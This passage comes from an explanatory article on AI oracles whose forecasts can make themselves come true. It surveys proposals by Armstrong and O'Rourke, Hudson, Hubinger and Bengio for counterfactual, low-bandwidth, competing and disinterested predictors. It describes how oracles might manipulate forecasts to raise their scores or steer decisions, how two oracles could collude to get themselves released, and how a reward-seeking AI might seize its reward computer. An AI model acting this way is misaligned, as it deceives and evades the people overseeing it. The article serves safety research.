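*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version without real erasures. The system works out its answer using a modified model of the world in which nobody sees the answer, and the operators can then read every answer. This avoids the wait, but it works only if the designers can make the right change to the model. The paper also points out that people who ask about future dangers want to use the forecast to stop it from coming true. A counterfactual oracle is useful here because it describes the accident that would happen if nobody were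 warned.

### When hiding the answer is not enough

People who don't get an answer may ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate the second attempt. If the operators always asked again and published the second answer, the oracle would be scored on a price of £30 plus 0.8 times the second answer. An oracle that gives the same answer both times would be accurate only at £150. If they asked again half the time, the accurate forecast would be about £108. Hudson and Treutlein expect that operators would want all their questions answered and would rephrase those whose answers were hidden, which would push training back towards self-fulfilling forecasts.

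The same problem arises with several oracles. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer is hidden but that people will read the other's. With the share-price numbers, if one predicts £100, the other predicts £110, the first revises its forecast to £118, and they continue towards £150. This happens even if neither oracle has the goal of making a self-fulfilling forecast.

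A stricter design would have the oracle predict a world in which it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want answers and might build another oracle, so it would have to predict a world where nobody can build one. Hudson and Treutlein point out that nobody knows how to train for this, because no real cases come from such a world. The oracle's forecasts would also be less useful. A world without AI might still produce good research on AI safety, but not a good policy for delaying the release of advanced AI.

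Even the original design can answer the wrong question when people intend to act on the forecast. Suppose a ministry uses an oracle's price forecast to set its grain purchases each month. The oracle would predict the price in a month when the ministry got no forecast and had to improvise. The more the ministry relied on the oracle, the less that month would resemble an ordinary one. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a related point that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden.

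Hiding answers also does very little to restrain an oracle that cares about later questions. In the earlier two-question example, exaggerating added 0.01 to the present loss and reduced the next one by 0.19. If the system scores only a fraction e of the answers, the exaggeration costs 0.01e on average. The next question is easier only if people read the present answer, so the oracle expects to gain 0.19 × w × e × (1 − e), where w is the weight it gives to the next question. The oracle therefore exaggerates when w is above

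0.01 ÷ [0.19 × (1 − e)].

When one answer in a hundred is hidden, this threshold is about 0.053, almost the same as when none are hidden. The counterfactual design prevents an answer from improving its own score by changing the event, but it needs episodic myopia to remove the incentive to influence later questions.

Training on hidden cases also doesn't determine the system's goals. Hudson and Treutlein compare the system to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight, and who may choose an answer about that fictional world to impress real friends. An oracle could likewise describe a world where its answer stays hidden, but choose its words for their effect on the real world. They would prefer something like Byrnes's self-unaware oracle, but expect it to be much harder to build.

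### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle. People read every answer, but the oracle can only choose from a short list that the operators believe to be safe. For example, they might list n companies and ask which share will perform best next week. If the chosen share comes in at rank r, the oracle earns

(n − r)/(n − 1).

With ten companies, the oracle earns a score of 1 for naming the best share, 8/9 for the second-best and 0 for the worst. Because it can only choose from a list, it can't write a persuasive message or hide advice in the digits of a profit forecast. But it can still make its answer true. Suppose three shares would gain 8%, 5% and 2% if the oracle said nothing, and naming a share adds 4 percentage points to its gain. Naming the second share would raise its gain to 9%, above the first share's 8%, so the oracle would earn a score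 of 1 by naming either of them.

If naming a share added only 1 point, only the first would earn full marks. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. They recommend such questions, along with those whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer. To recognise these questions, the operators need some idea of how people will react to the answers.

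In this design, people act on the answer before scoring it, so it can handle some questions that a counterfactual oracle can't. For instance, operators could ask which of several research projects to fund, fund both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They could judge this themselves, but the oracle would then have a reason to influence their judgement.

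The oracle must care only about its present answer, since a series of harmless answers could add up to a dangerous message. Suppose the operators think any message of up to five bits is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can only check the two halves together, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets them both released. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues consider such collusion especially likely between copies of the same system, because they share the same goals.

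Nobody has proved that a given list is safe. An oracle that can say only "war" or "peace" might still start a war.

### Asking what each action would lead to

Another approach is to ask the oracle what will happen under each action that people might take in response to its forecast. If the question specifies the reaction, the forecast can't influence the outcome by changing that reaction, as Hudson explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024).

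But the forecasts can still affect which action people choose. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 study of the problem. In a product launch version of the example, plan A gives a 50% chance of releasing on time and plan B gives 25%. The company follows whichever plan looks better and scores the forecast for that plan with the logarithmic rule. If the oracle forecasts both plans honestly, the company picks A and the oracle's expected score is −0.693. If it gives an honest forecast for B but claims that A has only a 20% chance, the company picks B and the expected score rises to −0.562. The false forecast for A doesn't lower the oracle's score, because the company never tries plan A.

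Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single forecaster when the company always chooses the plan that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designers don't have to say which ones are good. Hudson discusses two ways around the result. The company could sometimes choose plans at random, but every plan, including the disastrous ones, would need some chance of being chosen. Alternatively, the company could let the forecaster choose the plan and reward it based on the outcome, but someone would then have to specify which outcomes are good.

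### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's own solution is to ask two or more predictors and reward each for being more accurate than the others. With two predictors,

reward to the first = its score − the second's score,

and the second receives the same amount with the sign reversed. Choosing a more predictable plan raises both scores, so it doesn't help either predictor against the other. The group comparison in GRPO discourages weak steering for a similar reason.

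Suppose the company uses the most favourable forecast it receives for each plan. If both predictors claim that A has a 20% chance, the company picks B and both have an expected reward of zero. But if one of them reported the true 50%, the company would pick A, and the honest predictor would gain an expected 0.223 from the other. If one predictor instead overstated B's chances as 60%, the company would pick B, and that predictor would lose an expected 0.25 or so to an honest rival.

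Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the company takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest. He also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this property must be zero-sum like this one, so such incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident.

Forecasts for actions that nobody takes may still be wrong, though the predictors get no reward for making them wrong. If the company chooses at random among several acceptable plans, it can give the predictors an incentive to forecast all of them honestly, without risking a terrible plan.

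Hudson tested the method on a simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. To maximize the incentive to steer the decision, he trained the predictors with gradients that ran through their effect on it. Without competition, predictors became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When predictors competed, both accuracy and results continued to improve. Competition also removed manipulation that a predictor had already learned. One version, which compared two forecasts from the same model, did this faster than training that ignored the forecast's influence.

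The main proofs assume that the predictors all know the true probabilities, and nobody has yet shown that the method works outside simple simulations. The actions also have to be described in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much he would enjoy each restaurant but doesn't specify what he would order. A forecast that he won't enjoy his meal could lead him to order something cheap, which would make the forecast come true. Hudson proposes narrowing the choice in stages, from cuisine to restaurant to dish, and shows that such a search needs few comparisons even when there are many possible actions. For a published forecast, though, the action would have to include how everyone else reacts. A company can specify its own plan but not the response of every supplier and investor.

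### Conditioning a language model on an imagined world

A question can also specify facts about the world instead of an action. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests that a language model might predict what would happen in an imaginary world if given a description of it. Hubinger and colleagues developed this idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). For example, operators might ask for a research article from a world where nobody has built advanced AI. The model's answer does not exist in that world, so it cannot be a self-fulfilling forecast.

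This requires the model to treat the description as evidence about a world and predict accurately from it, which training on ordinary text doesn't guarantee. Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the predicted author might be a dangerous AI. If a prompt gives an article a date decades in the future, the model may infer that an AI wrote it and imitate that AI's work, including any hidden purpose. They suggest writing prompts that make a human author more likely. Their case is largely conceptual. They consider conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models, but they describe problems that could be fatal.

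### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues doubt that imitating human text is a safe starting point, because the system might also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they argue against training AI to maximise reward. They compare a trained AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish until it is fully grown and realises it can take the fish. A capable system might likewise seize the computer that records its rewards and stop people from taking it back. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without acting on goals of its own.

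Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal account of its central part, the Predictor. They want it to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities someone would reach by starting from broad initial beliefs and updating them correctly on a fixed set of data. Ordinary text enters the data as a record of what somebody said. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society made a claim about gravity, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately how likely the claim was to be true.

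Training must also be consequence-invariant, so developers can't reward, rank or select versions according to what happens after they release their forecasts. This excludes reinforcement learning on live outcomes, as well as keeping whichever version has the best live record, which would undo myopic training. Developers can still add observed outcomes to the data for a later training run, so the system could drift from one version to the next.

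The Predictor still has to account for the effect that publishing a forecast can have on the event. For each possible forecast q, Bengio and colleagues have it estimate the probability of the event if q is published. Ordinary code outside the Predictor, which they call the scaffold, then looks for a q that equals the Predictor's estimate for that q. If there are several, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect. In the war example, it could choose 30% instead of 80% because war is less likely after the lower forecast.

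A guardrail can also withhold an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability q are ln(q/(1 − q)). Suppose the chance of war would be 20% if the oracle said nothing. Publishing 30% raises the log-odds by 0.54, and publishing 80% raises them by 2.77, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would allow the first forecast and block the second. This assumes that saying nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the effects of permitted answers could add up. Ten answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.5 would take a 20% chance of war to 97%.

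Under these rules, people choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, but someone still has to say which outcomes are harmful. Bengio and colleagues reply that an imperfect definition of harm is less dangerous here, because only the guardrail uses it and training never optimises for it.

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. It states that

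probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Nobody can calculate either in practice.

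Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require it to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real mistakes might be far from independent, since a single false belief about which replies are harmless could cause all of them.

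They also define consequence-invariance mathematically, by requiring that certain relabellings of the future leave the training process unchanged. In one example, forecasts influence whether a number moves left or right. A Predictor that meets the definition can still pull the number towards zero from both sides, though it can't push it towards a chosen point on one side from every starting position. This matters for Bostrom's worry because pulling the number towards zero would also make it easier to predict. To exclude such behaviour, the design has to rely on the ban on rewarding consequences and on how closely the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior.

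Bengio and colleagues' paper makes more limited claims than *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), in which LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, announced the paper as a "fundamental shift" in developing safe AI. The paper specifies what the process for labelling text must achieve, but it gives no complete algorithm and leaves experiments to future work. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a Predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words, or contain a hidden process that pursues a goal. They argue that such a process would either show up in the Predictor's explanations or need an improbable pattern of errors.

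LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, describes a wider system in which a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator checks them. Developers could also put the Predictor inside an agent that takes actions, and the theorem doesn't show that such an agent would be safe.
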